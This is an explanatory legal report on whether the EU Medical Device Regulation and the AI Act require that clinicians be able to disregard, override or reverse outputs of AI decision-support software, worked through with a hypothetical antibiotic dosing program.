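# Clinician override of AI decision-support software under the EU Medical Device Regulation

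## What is clinical decision-support software, and which EU rules cover it?

Clinical decision-support software uses a patient's data to give a clinician information for a decision, such as a suspected diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested dose. The clinician makes the decision and carries it out. EU law treats most of these programs as medical devices. They fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), or Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which also covers pacemakers and infusion pumps. If a program uses artificial intelligence, the AI Act also applies.

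Both laws bear on what a clinician can do when the software seems to be wrong. The AI Act uses the verbs "disregard", "override" and "reverse" for this but doesn't define them. In this report, disregarding an output means not using it, overriding it means replacing it with one's own decision, and reversing it means undoing an effect it has already had.

### What the software does

Clinical decision-support software combines general medical knowledge and algorithms with a specific patient's data to make recommendations about that patient's diagnosis, prognosis, monitoring or treatment. This is the usual description, and it comes from the June 2025 revision of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The group consists of representatives of the member states and is chaired by the Commission. Its guidance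 does not bind the courts, but manufacturers depart from it at their own risk.

The best-known kind of clinical decision-support software analyses medical images. Some programs mark possible tumours on X-rays or analyse brain scans of patients with suspected stroke. Others assess skin lesions or check the eye for glaucoma.

Risk scores are older and often much simpler. Doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score every day to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and to help decide whether to prescribe a drug to prevent clots. They could work it out on paper. Newer scores combine breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse.

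Dosing software calculates how much of a drug a particular patient should have. It exists for chemotherapy, insulin and anticoagulants, and for anticoagulants it bases the dose on a blood-clotting test. The calculated dose can go straight into a prescription, so there are few steps between an error and the patient.

In all these cases the software works in decision-support mode, meaning it informs a clinician, who decides and acts. The same calculation can also run in a closed loop, where the software acts on the result without a person in between, and EU law treats this quite differently. For example, a program that recommends an insulin dose to a person is decision support, while one that calculates the dose and controls the pump itself is a closed loop.

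### When software counts as a medical device

Under the MDR's recitals, software is a medical device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. General-purpose software, such as a word processor, is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

For some years it was unclear whether this could apply to software that only advises. Philips France sold software for anaesthesia and intensive care. Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices* reports that it used a patient's data to alert the prescribing doctor to side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses. French law required prescribing software to pass a national certification procedure. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged that rule before the Conseil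 d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on prescribing software in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), case C-329/16, known as *Snitem*. Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe it as the Court's first decision on stand-alone software as a medical device. According to Garnier's summary in *Why the EU Considers Prescription Support Software a Medical Device*, the Court held that prescribing software is a device when one of its functions uses patient-specific data, in particular to detect contraindications and interactions. This applies even if the software never acts directly on the human body. Agence Europe reported in *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices* that the Court also barred member states from holding up CE-marked software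 by demanding an additional national certificate.

The judges were applying an older directive, which the MDR has since replaced. Their reasoning still applies because the MDR also defines a device by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends. It lists prediction and prognosis among those purposes, so there is little doubt that the definition covers software that calculates risk scores for medical use.

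From this the Medical Device Coordination Group derives its working definition of medical device software as software that its manufacturer intends for one of the medical purposes in the definition of a device. The software must do more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, and it must do so for the benefit of individual patients. Its potential for harm is not considered at this stage. Even simple software can qualify. National authorities agreed in the Group's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026) that an app offering routine medical calculations is a device, even though a pocket calculator could often do the same job. They decided that an app estimating a user's risk of sexually transmitted infection is not a device, because it based the estimate on the behaviour of the user and the user's contacts and used no physiological data about the individual.

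Much decision support now appears inside the hospital's electronic patient record. A module that analyses the patient's data and recommends a therapy is a medical device, even though the record, as a store of documents, is not. If clinicians see the module's output on the record system's screens, then under the guidance the module's manufacturer should include those screens in its usability and clinical evaluation. This matters for override because the button that dismisses a suggestion may be in another company's software, and the module's manufacturer still has to check that it works for the clinician.

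According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, some programs for health professionals fall outside the US definition of a device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently check the basis of the recommendation. Exempt software includes drug-interaction warnings, the function that made the Philips program a device in Europe. So in the EU, the clinician's ability to check and reject an output does not exempt the software from device law. It is relevant when the manufacturer assesses risk, but the Johner Institute is sceptical of the common argument that a doctor will look at the output anyway. The doctor's check may make harm less likely, but the manufacturer has to prove that it does. One reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system.

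### From intended purpose to CE mark

A manufacturer begins with the intended purpose, which is the use described in the device's label, instructions for use (IFU), promotional material and clinical evaluation. In the IFU, the manufacturer explains what the device is for, how to use it safely, and its limits and precautions. Because promotional material counts too, a brochure promising that the software "finds the right dose for you" helps define the intended purpose, whatever the IFU says about clinical judgement. The Medical Device Coordination Group warns that a vague statement of purpose can put the software in the wrong class, and clinical evidence has to support every medical claim. According to the Johner Institute, many makers of decision-support software cannot or will not state the purpose clearly enough.

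A device's intended purpose determines its risk class, which can be I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) or III (high).

The device must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR that apply to it, whatever its class. These requirements cover the control of risks, including risks from use error. A use error is an act or omission by the user that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer's control measures. Any duty under the MDR to let clinicians override the software has to come mainly from the Annex I requirements.

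The manufacturer then assembles the technical documentation, which shows how the device meets Annex I. This documentation contains the design, risk management, test results, clinical evaluation and instructions for use. Complying with harmonised European standards is a recognised way to show conformity.

For software in class IIa or above, a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence that the software conforms to the MDR. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a member state has designated to assess devices, and there were 51 for the MDR by December 2025. Manufacturers of class I software declare conformity themselves. After either procedure, the manufacturer may affix the CE mark and sell the product throughout the Union. Member states may not obstruct it, but they may restrict the use of a type of device in respects that the MDR does not cover. After the sale, the manufacturer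 must monitor the device in use and report serious incidents.

### Rule 11

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR largely determines how much of this outside scrutiny a decision-support program gets. Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may lead to a serious deterioration of health or to surgery, and in class III if they may lead to death or an irreversible deterioration of health. The rule has separate wording for software that only monitors the body, and all other software is in class I.

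Very little is left over. The Medical Device Coordination Group takes the phrase about decisions to describe practically all software with a medical purpose. Its examples for class I are an app that calculates fertile days for people who want to conceive and another that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder. Its examples for the higher classes are closer to hospital work:

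- Class III: software that diagnoses from images so that doctors can decide on treatment in acute stroke.
- Class IIb: a mobile app that analyses a user's heartbeat, detects abnormalities and informs a physician, where the information is meant to guide the diagnosis.
- Class IIa: software that ranks the available chemotherapy options for a patient with a BRCA mutation, an inherited change that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

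The last of these may surprise. A wrong choice of chemotherapy can kill, and on the bare words of Rule 11 that would suggest class III. The group gets to IIa with the help of a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary body of regulators from around the world. The grid combines the patient's condition with the weight the software's information has in the decision:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
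|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Cancer is a critical condition, but a ranked list only informs the oncologist, so the software falls in class IIa. The group offers the grid as an illustration, and Rule 11 itself uses neither "informs" nor "drives". Under the legal text, the class depends on what the decision may cause. The guidance softens this to what is reasonably likely to follow if the information is wrong, and adds a second factor, how much the clinician relies on that information. A manufacturer that relies on the right-hand column will therefore have to persuade its notified body that the classification is correct.

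One example in the guidance shows that software can fall into a lower risk class when a human makes the treatment decision. Software that adapts the treatment of depression based on its own diagnostic feedback is in class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. If a specialist determines the therapy from the software's output, the software is in class IIa.

The June 2025 revision of the guidance did not change these principles. Sideri (2025) notes in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU* that the guidance now expressly includes AI software but gives very few examples of it, and calls this lack of examples an obvious omission.

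### The dispute over "inform" and "drive"

Under the old directive, much decision-support software was in class I and was sold without review by a notified body. Rule 11 ended that for new products, and manufacturers have complained about the rule since. Some products from the earlier regime may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions.

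The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would reword Rule 11 to move some software to a lower class, and would reduce the role of notified bodies in assessing class IIa and IIb devices. The new wording refers to output that "confers a clinical benefit". It would classify software by the patient's healthcare situation and by whether the output informs or drives clinical management, which would put into law ideas that are now only guidance. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council adopt a change.

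COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, supports the aim but objects to the wording. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, it argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are so open to interpretation that neither manufacturers nor authorities could predict a product's class. COCIR would keep the patient's situation as a criterion, drop both clinical benefit and the distinction between informing and driving, and add "healthcare professional oversight" as a criterion.

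The complaint has merit. Suppose a program shows a dose next to a button marked "accept". Formally, the program informs the doctor, but if nearly every doctor on a busy ward presses the button, it is hard to deny that the program drives the treatment. The manufacturer must also choose a class before anyone knows how doctors will use the program. COCIR's alternative has a similar problem. If oversight lowers the class, the class depends on clinicians actually checking the output, and the Johner Institute's demand for proof applies to that assumption as much as to any other safety claim.

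### The AI Act, users and deployers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI in general. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) repeats this definition for the device sector. A model trained on patient records meets the definition, but a fixed formula like the stroke score above probably does not. Most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk AI systems, and their manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and the MDR, as NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) notes. Among other things, the AI Act adds requirements on human oversight, which apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The two laws also use different terms. The AI Act's "provider" is the MDR's "manufacturer", but its "deployer" is different from the MDR's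 "user". The user is the person who uses the device, such as a doctor on the ward, while the deployer is the person or body under whose authority it is used, usually the hospital. Hospital management is therefore normally responsible for the deployer's duties, even when a doctor is using the device.

### An example: dosing an antibiotic

The rules are easier to follow with an example, here a hypothetical device that suggests antibiotic doses for hospital patients. The drug damages the kidneys if its level in the blood is too high and fails to control the infection if the level is too low. The software reads two laboratory values, the concentration of the antibiotic and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. It also uses the patient's age and weight, the temperature and blood pressure from the bedside monitor, and the infusion pump's record of the doses so far. A model trained on data from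 earlier patients predicts how the concentration will change, and the screen shows a suggested dose, such as 750 mg every 12 hours. The doctor reads the suggestion and writes the prescription. The pharmacy and the pump receive nothing until the doctor has signed.

A doctor who disregards the suggestion closes it and leaves the existing prescription unchanged. A doctor who overrides it prescribes 500 mg instead. A doctor who has already signed for 750 mg can reverse that decision by cancelling the order, or by stopping the infusion if it has started. Reversal has a limit that the other two do not, because it does not remove the drug already infused.

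Because the software reads laboratory values, it may fall under the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples from the body, instead of the MDR. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, software that provides diagnostic information from such tests alone falls under the IVDR. If the software also uses other data, the manufacturer has to determine which source substantially drives its intended purpose. A deterioration score based on heart rate and breathing stays under the MDR even if a hospital adds blood results to it. A Down syndrome risk score based mainly on blood markers falls under the IVDR even though it also uses an ultrasound measurement.

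The dosing software could arguably fall under either the MDR or the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because its result depends heavily on two blood values. In favour of the MDR, the guidance lists drug planning systems as medical devices, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's manual places a kidney-function calculator, which cannot work without a creatinine value, in at least class IIa under the MDR's Rule 11. The example assumes that the manufacturer has weighed the arguments and concluded that the MDR applies. A version that used only blood results would probably fall under the IVDR.

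Its class is also debatable. A wrong dose can permanently damage a patient's kidneys or leave a severe infection untreated, so the literal text of Rule 11 puts it in class III. The international grid puts it in class IIb, because its suggestion drives the treatment of a critically ill patient. In both cases a notified body has to assess the device, and because it uses a trained model to make predictions, it is very likely a high-risk AI system too.

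## Does the MDR itself require that clinicians can override the software?

The MDR does not expressly require that clinicians can override the software. None of the 23 sections of Annex I, which sets out the general safety and performance requirements for devices, requires a manufacturer to let the user disregard, override or reverse what a program suggests. In most cases, a manufacturer of decision-support software still has to provide for override because several general requirements together make it necessary. The extent of this duty depends partly on the manufacturer's own risk analysis, so it is less certain than it would be under an express rule.

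### What Annex I contains

Sections 1 to 9, the general requirements, contain nothing about a user's power to reject an output. Sections 10 to 22, on design and manufacture, contain related requirements, but only for particular hazards. If a device emits hazardous radiation for a medical purpose, it must be "possible for the user to control the emissions". Devices that supply the patient with energy or substances, such as infusion pumps, need a way to set the amount accurately enough for safety. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must give lay users a procedure for verifying that the device will work as intended, and a warning if it has failed to produce a valid result. There is no equivalent requirement for a doctor reading a dose suggestion. Section 23 covers the label and the instructions for use.

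Annex I provides for user control in its sections on radiation and infusion but not for software, so a hospital cannot point to one sentence there and demand an override button. A manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the EU legislature omitted user control for software on purpose. That argument is not very convincing, because the sections on radiation and infusion add detail for particular technologies without displacing the general requirements, which apply to radiotherapy machines and dosing programs alike.

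Later amendments have not added an override requirement. The current consolidated version of the MDR dates from 19 July 2026, according to the European Union's legal database. Two delegated regulations took effect that day, but both concern other matters. They exempt more implants and class III devices from certain documentation checks and clinical investigations, as the certification group BSI explains in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026).

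The pending revision of the MDR would not add an override duty either. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would change Annex I only in its provisions on nanomaterials, materials of human or animal origin, IT security and labelling. However, a new Article 5(8) would let the Commission amend the general requirements by delegated act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that the Commission would then have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. An express override duty could therefore enter Annex I that way. The German Medical Association (2026) doubts that this method would protect patients as well as the AI Act does, because the AI Act also places duties on deployers, such as assigning human oversight. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's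 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Starting from the intended purpose

For now, the duty to allow overrides has to come from the MDR's general requirements. The antibiotic software from the previous section illustrates how this works. Suppose a patient's kidney function has been getting worse since the morning's blood test. The software still uses the morning's creatinine value and suggests 750 mg every 12 hours, but the right dose is now 500 mg.

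Section 1 of Annex I requires a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intended and to suit its intended purpose in normal conditions of use. If the manufacturer states that the software informs a doctor, who decides on the dose, the doctor must be able to choose a dose other than the one it suggests. The software would not suit that purpose if its prescribing form took only the suggested dose, or if "accept" were the only way to leave the screen.

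It is not enough for the dosing software's suggestions to be usually right, because normal use includes the patients for whom they are wrong. Section 1 permits risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. For diagnostic devices, Section 15 requires "sufficient" accuracy and requires the manufacturer to state the limits of that accuracy. Annex I therefore allows for outputs that are sometimes wrong.

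This part of the derivation is firm and needs no risk analysis, but it depends on the intended purpose, which the manufacturer writes. If a manufacturer described its product as determining the dose by itself, Section 1 could not be used to require that the product work only as decision support. The manufacturer would need clinical evidence for that stronger claim and would probably face a stricter risk class, so few have a reason to try. A more likely problem is a product whose instructions leave the decision to the doctor but whose screens give the doctor little room to make it. Such a product is not suitable for its stated purpose.

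Section 1 gives firmer support for disregarding and overriding a suggestion than for reversing one. A doctor who decides on a dose must be able to ignore the suggested dose or replace it. Reversal comes after the decision and means undoing an order in the hospital's prescribing system or an infusion in a pump, which other companies often make. Whether the maker of the dosing software has to provide for reversal depends on its risk analysis.

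### From the hazard to the control

Section 3 requires the manufacturer to run a risk management system throughout the device's lifetime. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards and estimate the risks that arise during intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

An outdated laboratory value is a foreseeable hazard for any program that reads laboratory values. It is also foreseeable that a tired doctor will sign the suggestion without checking when the blood was taken. A ward might misuse the software by running it for dialysis patients, whom the manufacturer has excluded and for whom the doctor has particular reason to reject the output. The manufacturer cannot leave such cases out of the risk file on the ground that a careful doctor would have noticed.

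The manufacturer must therefore examine the risk of a wrong dose, but the result is much less certain because it depends on estimates. The manufacturer estimates how often the software will suggest a wrong dose, how often doctors will catch the error, and how badly patients will be harmed if they don't. A notified body can challenge these estimates, and Section 3 requires the manufacturer to update them with information from the market. If the manufacturer assumed that doctors would catch nine wrong doses in ten, but hospital reports suggest they catch five, it has to reassess the risk and, if necessary, change the controls.

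The same analysis has to cover the opposite mistake, in which a doctor could replace a correct 750 mg with 500 mg and leave the infection untreated. Making overrides easier makes this error easier too, so risk analysis under the MDR does not always favour making them as easy as possible.

Once the manufacturer has found an unacceptable risk, Section 4 prescribes the order in which to look for a remedy. For the wrong antibiotic dose, the order might work out like this:

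1. **Safe design and manufacture.** The software gives no suggestion if the creatinine value is older than a set limit. It sends nothing to the pharmacy before the doctor signs, and the doctor can enter a different dose.
2. **Protection measures, including alarms if necessary, for risks that the manufacturer cannot eliminate.** A warning appears when creatinine is rising or when the suggestion differs sharply from the current dose.
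3. **Information for safety and, where appropriate, training.** The instructions for use warn that the suggestion may be too high when kidney function is changing quickly.

Manufacturers often state in their manuals that the software does not replace clinical judgement. This statement is information for safety, which comes last in Section 4's order of priority for risk controls. If the manufacturer could have reduced the risk by letting the doctor edit the dose, it cannot lock the dose field and rely on the statement instead. This follows from the wording of Section 4 and does not depend on an estimate of the risk.

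Manufacturers have more freedom in choosing among design measures. Under Section 2, reducing risks "as far as possible" means doing so without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer could reject a rule that a second doctor must approve every dose, for example, because the delay might harm patients with severe infections. It would be much harder to argue that an editable dose field does more harm than good. Section 4 also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so if comparable products let the doctor change the dose, a manufacturer whose product does not will need to explain why.

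The case for deriving an override requirement from the MDR is strongest when the manufacturer itself relies on the doctor. Many manufacturers do, arguing that a doctor looks at the output anyway. If the manufacturer cites this review in the risk file as the reason a wrong dose will rarely reach a patient, the review becomes a risk control. It works only if the doctor can act on what they find. The manufacturer then has to provide an override and show that it reduces the risk as described in the file.

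A manufacturer could avoid this by assuming that the doctor catches none of the software's errors. It would then have to show that the residual risk is acceptable even if every wrong suggestion reaches a patient. Without exceptional evidence, a notified body is unlikely to accept that for an antibiotic that can permanently damage the kidneys.

Manufacturers also have to decide under Section 4 whether clinicians need a quick way to cancel an order, and the answer will vary between products. If a drug is given every 12 hours, a doctor who discovers the error after the first infusion can still prevent the second, so being able to cancel quickly removes a good part of the risk. If the drug is given as a single large dose, it might remove almost none. Two careful manufacturers could therefore reach different conclusions and both comply.

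### Use error and software faults

A doctor may be able to override the software but find it hard to do so. Suppose that "accept" is a large green button, while choosing another dose means going through two menus and writing a compulsory explanation. The doctor will manage this on a quiet afternoon, but on a night shift with thirty patients, some wrong doses will go through because correcting them takes too long.

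Section 5 of Annex I to the MDR requires the manufacturer to reduce as far as possible the risks of use error that come from the device's ergonomic features and the environment in which it will be used. The manufacturer must also "give consideration" to users' knowledge, experience and training, which is a weaker obligation. MDCG 2025-6, a joint FAQ from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, states in its answer to question 17 that the MDR requires manufacturers to apply usability engineering to AI devices and to document it. A manufacturer that provides an override thus has to consider whether clinicians can find it and use it under working conditions.

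It is unclear whether a doctor who trusts a wrong suggestion has made a use error. The doctor's signature leads to a result that neither the manufacturer nor the doctor wanted, which fits the definition. A manufacturer might prefer this reading because it attributes the mistake to the user. One could equally say that the doctor used the software as intended and that its output was at fault. The choice of reading makes little difference to the duty to control the risk, since a wrong output is a hazard under Sections 3 and 4 either way. It may affect whether the manufacturer looks for a remedy in the user interface or in the model.

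Section 17, which covers software specifically, gives only limited support for override. The software must work repeatably, reliably and in line with its intended use, and the manufacturer must have adopted appropriate means to eliminate or reduce the risks resulting from a single fault. For example, if the connection to the laboratory fails and the dosing software goes on calculating from yesterday's values, an obvious way to limit the consequences is to let the doctor prescribe without the software.

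This rule is harder to apply to a poor prediction from a working model, because nothing has broken. The model may even be perfectly repeatable and produce the same wrong dose every time it receives the same data. Section 17 therefore supports a manual alternative when the software fails, but on its own it is a weak basis for a right to override ordinary suggestions.

The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, verification and validation. Once a manufacturer decides to use override as a risk control, it must therefore test the override like any other safety function. For example, if a doctor changes the software's suggested antibiotic dose from 750 mg to 500 mg, one test would check that 500 mg reaches the prescription and that the software doesn't restore 750 mg when the screen next refreshes. If the doctor works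 on a phone or tablet, the manufacturer must also allow for the screen's size and contrast and for the surrounding light and noise.

### Human oversight as a risk control

The joint FAQ supports the derivation but does not settle it. According to its introduction, the MDR covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. In their answer to question 18, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Board derive the legal obligation to build in human oversight from the AI Act, and say only that the MDR supports this obligation by requiring safe design. This is consistent with Annex I, which contains no express duty.

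Question 19, the important one for the MDR, is whether human oversight can be part of a manufacturer's existing risk management, for instance as a "stop" button. The answer is that it can, and that manufacturers should prioritize design, then protection measures, then information. Oversight then belongs in the same risk file as every other control, and a manufacturer can't leave it to the hospital alone. OpenRegulatory, a vendor of compliance templates and software, adds in *MDCG 2025-6: MDR/IVDR and the AI Act interplay* (2026) that a stop button alone is not an oversight strategy. It advises manufacturers to specify who can ignore, override or stop the output and what training those people need.

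According to the FAQ, how much oversight a device needs depends on the risk, the level of autonomy and the context of use. In its example of robotic surgery, a healthcare professional oversees the operation and can override the system to varying degrees. But with a highly autonomous surgical device, the software "should not allow human intervention in critical parts of the surgical operation" if intervening would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer must address this in its risk assessment.

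If a surgeon who is not ready to take over by hand stops a robot that has opened a blood vessel and is about to close it, the patient may be in more danger than if the robot had continued. The example is loosely worded, and a manufacturer could read it as permission to lock the surgeon out for the whole of every critical phase. A narrower reading, under which the manufacturer may block only interventions that would themselves endanger the patient, fits Annex I better.

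The surgical example is a good reason not to read an absolute right of override into the MDR, but it has less force for decision support. A doctor who rejects the 750 mg suggestion does not interrupt a procedure. The patient stays on the existing prescription until the doctor writes another. That may be harmful if it lasts, but there is usually time to think. To justify a locked dose field with the surgical example, a manufacturer of dosing software would have to identify a moment when the doctor's refusal is itself dangerous, and it is hard to see what that would be. Reversal is a little closer to surgery, because stopping an infusion halfway leaves the patient with a partial dose, and the doctor has to know how much the patient has received before prescribing the next one.

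Like other guidance of this kind, the FAQ is not legally binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group published it on 19 June 2025 as a first set of answers and promised continuous updates. No revision appears to have followed, and OpenRegulatory still listed the June 2025 version as current on 12 August 2026. The FAQ gives 2 August 2027 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices, but the EU has since postponed those duties by a year. The answers on risk control do not depend on that date.

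### Can a clinician always ignore the screen?

One objection is that a duty to permit overrides would be unnecessary, because decision-support software only displays information, which a doctor can always ignore when prescribing.

Some products don't need an override function. If a risk calculator runs in its own window and has no connection to other systems, the doctor can disregard its result by closing the window. For such a product, an express duty to provide an override would add a line to the technical documentation without making patients safer.

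Ignoring a suggestion may not be enough to reject it when the software passes its output to another system. If the suggested dose is already filled in on the order form, a doctor who pays no attention to it may end up prescribing it. Section 14 of Annex I requires that devices intended for use together be safe as a combination, and that the manufacturer reduce the risks of harmful interaction between software and its IT environment. A manufacturer whose software feeds suggestions into a hospital's prescribing system therefore has to examine what happens there when the doctor does nothing.

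The objection also depends on the software showing something that the clinician can ignore. A program that warns of deterioration can fail to raise an alert, and one that sorts scans by urgency can put a stroke patient's scan at the bottom of the list. In these cases the clinician needs a way to act without the software's prompting, for example by moving the scan to the top.

The requirements in Annex I also reflect the danger of ignoring a device. Under Section 18, devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters must have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. An alarm that staff can dismiss without noticing it defeats that requirement. The manufacturer has to let clinicians reject false alarms while making real ones hard to overlook, and the fact that clinicians can always ignore the device does not show how to do this.

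Standalone software that only displays its output does not need an express override rule, because the clinician can disregard the output. For connected software, an express rule would give notified bodies a fixed requirement to check. At present, they have to examine the manufacturer's reasoning product by product. The AI Act will supply such a rule, but only for high-risk systems. That probably excludes risk scores with a fixed formula. It also excludes most software that hospitals build for their own use under the MDR's in-house exemption, because such software does not need a notified body. The requirements of Annex I of the MDR still apply to both, and the duty to allow override will continue to depend on the manufacturer's or hospital's own risk analysis.

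## What does the AI Act require on override, and from when?

From 2 August 2028, Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, will require manufacturers of most AI medical devices to enable people to disregard, override or reverse an output. This requirement is more explicit than anything in the MDR, but it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it is not yet clear how much that phrase limits it. A proposal now before the European Parliament and the Council could also remove medical devices from Article 14 before it applies to them.

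### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, consolidated as of 27 July 2026. Amendments to the AI Act took effect that day, but none changed Article 14.

The basic duty is in paragraph 1, which requires manufacturers to design and develop a high-risk AI system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because this duty concerns design, a sentence in the manual telling doctors to be careful will not meet it. If the antibiotic software from the earlier sections has an override that doctors on a night shift can't find, they can hardly oversee the software effectively.

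Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Manufacturers therefore cannot use oversight as a substitute for meeting those requirements.

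Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must identify either kind before it sells the product. For example, an editable dose field is a built-in measure, while a rule that a pharmacist checks every dose for patients with unstable kidney function would be a measure for the hospital. The hospital's own duties are in Article 26.

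Paragraph 3 does not rank these two kinds of measure, but for dosing software, the MDR's order of priority for risk controls favours the editable field.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. For the antibiotic software, they might look like this:

| Point | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The doctor knows that the software does badly when kidney function changes quickly, and can see when laboratory values stop arriving |
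| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders warn the doctor against accepting doses out of habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which creatinine value the software used and when the laboratory measured it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The doctor closes the suggestion, prescribes 500 mg instead of 750 mg, or cancels the order |
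| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | The ward can switch the software off and go back to prescribing by hand |

These abilities depend on one another. A doctor who can't see that the creatinine value dates from the morning has little reason to reject the dose, even if rejecting it is easy.

The abilities are for the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", whom the hospital chooses. For decision support, the obvious person is the doctor who writes the prescription. If a hospital named only the head of department, a literal reading of paragraph 4 would give the override to someone who is rarely at the bedside. The MDR would help here, because software meant to inform the treating doctor's decision has to let that doctor decide.

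Article 14(5) requires at least two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 14 has no such rule for medical decisions, so a single doctor can accept or reject a recommended dose.

### Overriding an output and stopping the system

Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so the doctor must be able to decide about each individual patient and dose. A setting that only lets the hospital disable the software permanently is not enough. Point (d) does not require the doctor to give a reason or get a colleague's approval.

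Point (e) concerns the running system and mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Suppose the laboratory changes the unit in which it reports creatinine, and the dosing software misreads the value for every patient. Doctors could override each wrong dose, but some would slip through, so stopping the software would be much safer. If the software is right about 29 patients and wrong about the thirtieth, stopping it would take useful suggestions away from the other 29. A manufacturer therefore can't offer a stop button in place of an override, or the reverse.

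The safe state depends on the product. Dosing software should probably stop making suggestions, clear any unsigned ones, such as an old 750 mg suggestion still in the order form, and show staff that it is off. It should not cancel prescriptions that doctors have already signed, because those patients still need their antibiotic.

"Reverse" is the hardest of the three verbs to apply to decision support, because the output alone does nothing to the patient. Once a doctor has signed for 750 mg, a manufacturer could argue that the prescription is the doctor's own decision and no longer an output, so point (d) does not apply to it. The verb would then mean very little for decision support. But point (b) of the same paragraph expressly mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions", so the legislature had such systems in mind.

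A sensible middle position would require the manufacturer to let the doctor withdraw anything its software has passed on, such as a dose the software entered in the order form. Cancelling a signed order would then be a matter for the prescribing system and the manufacturer's risk analysis under the MDR. No court has had to decide this, because Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices.

### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

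According to the summary of Article 14 on the Commission's website, humans "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system". The summary is not legally binding, and the article itself is less strict, since paragraph 4 requires the manufacturer to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The wording allows two readings. A manufacturer could conclude that it may leave out an ability that doesn't suit its product, while a stricter notified body could conclude that all five are mandatory and that the phrase only affects how the manufacturer provides them. The joint FAQ on AI devices, MDCG 2025-6, is closer to the manufacturer's reading, as it gives the example of a surgical robot that should block human intervention in critical parts of an operation.

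The disagreement has limited practical importance for decision support. It is hard to think of a case where it would be inappropriate for a doctor to disregard a suggested dose or prescribe another, and an editable field is easy to provide. The phrase has more effect on reversal and on the stop function. A stand-alone risk calculator has nothing to reverse, and closing its window stops it. A proper stop procedure is clearly proportionate for software that feeds doses into a whole hospital's orders.

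The manufacturer makes this judgement first, and the notified body then reviews it. Neither has much guidance so far. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and for harmonised standards. The standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Point (b) requires the manufacturer to enable people "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, but does not require the manufacturer to show that they over-rely on it any less. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

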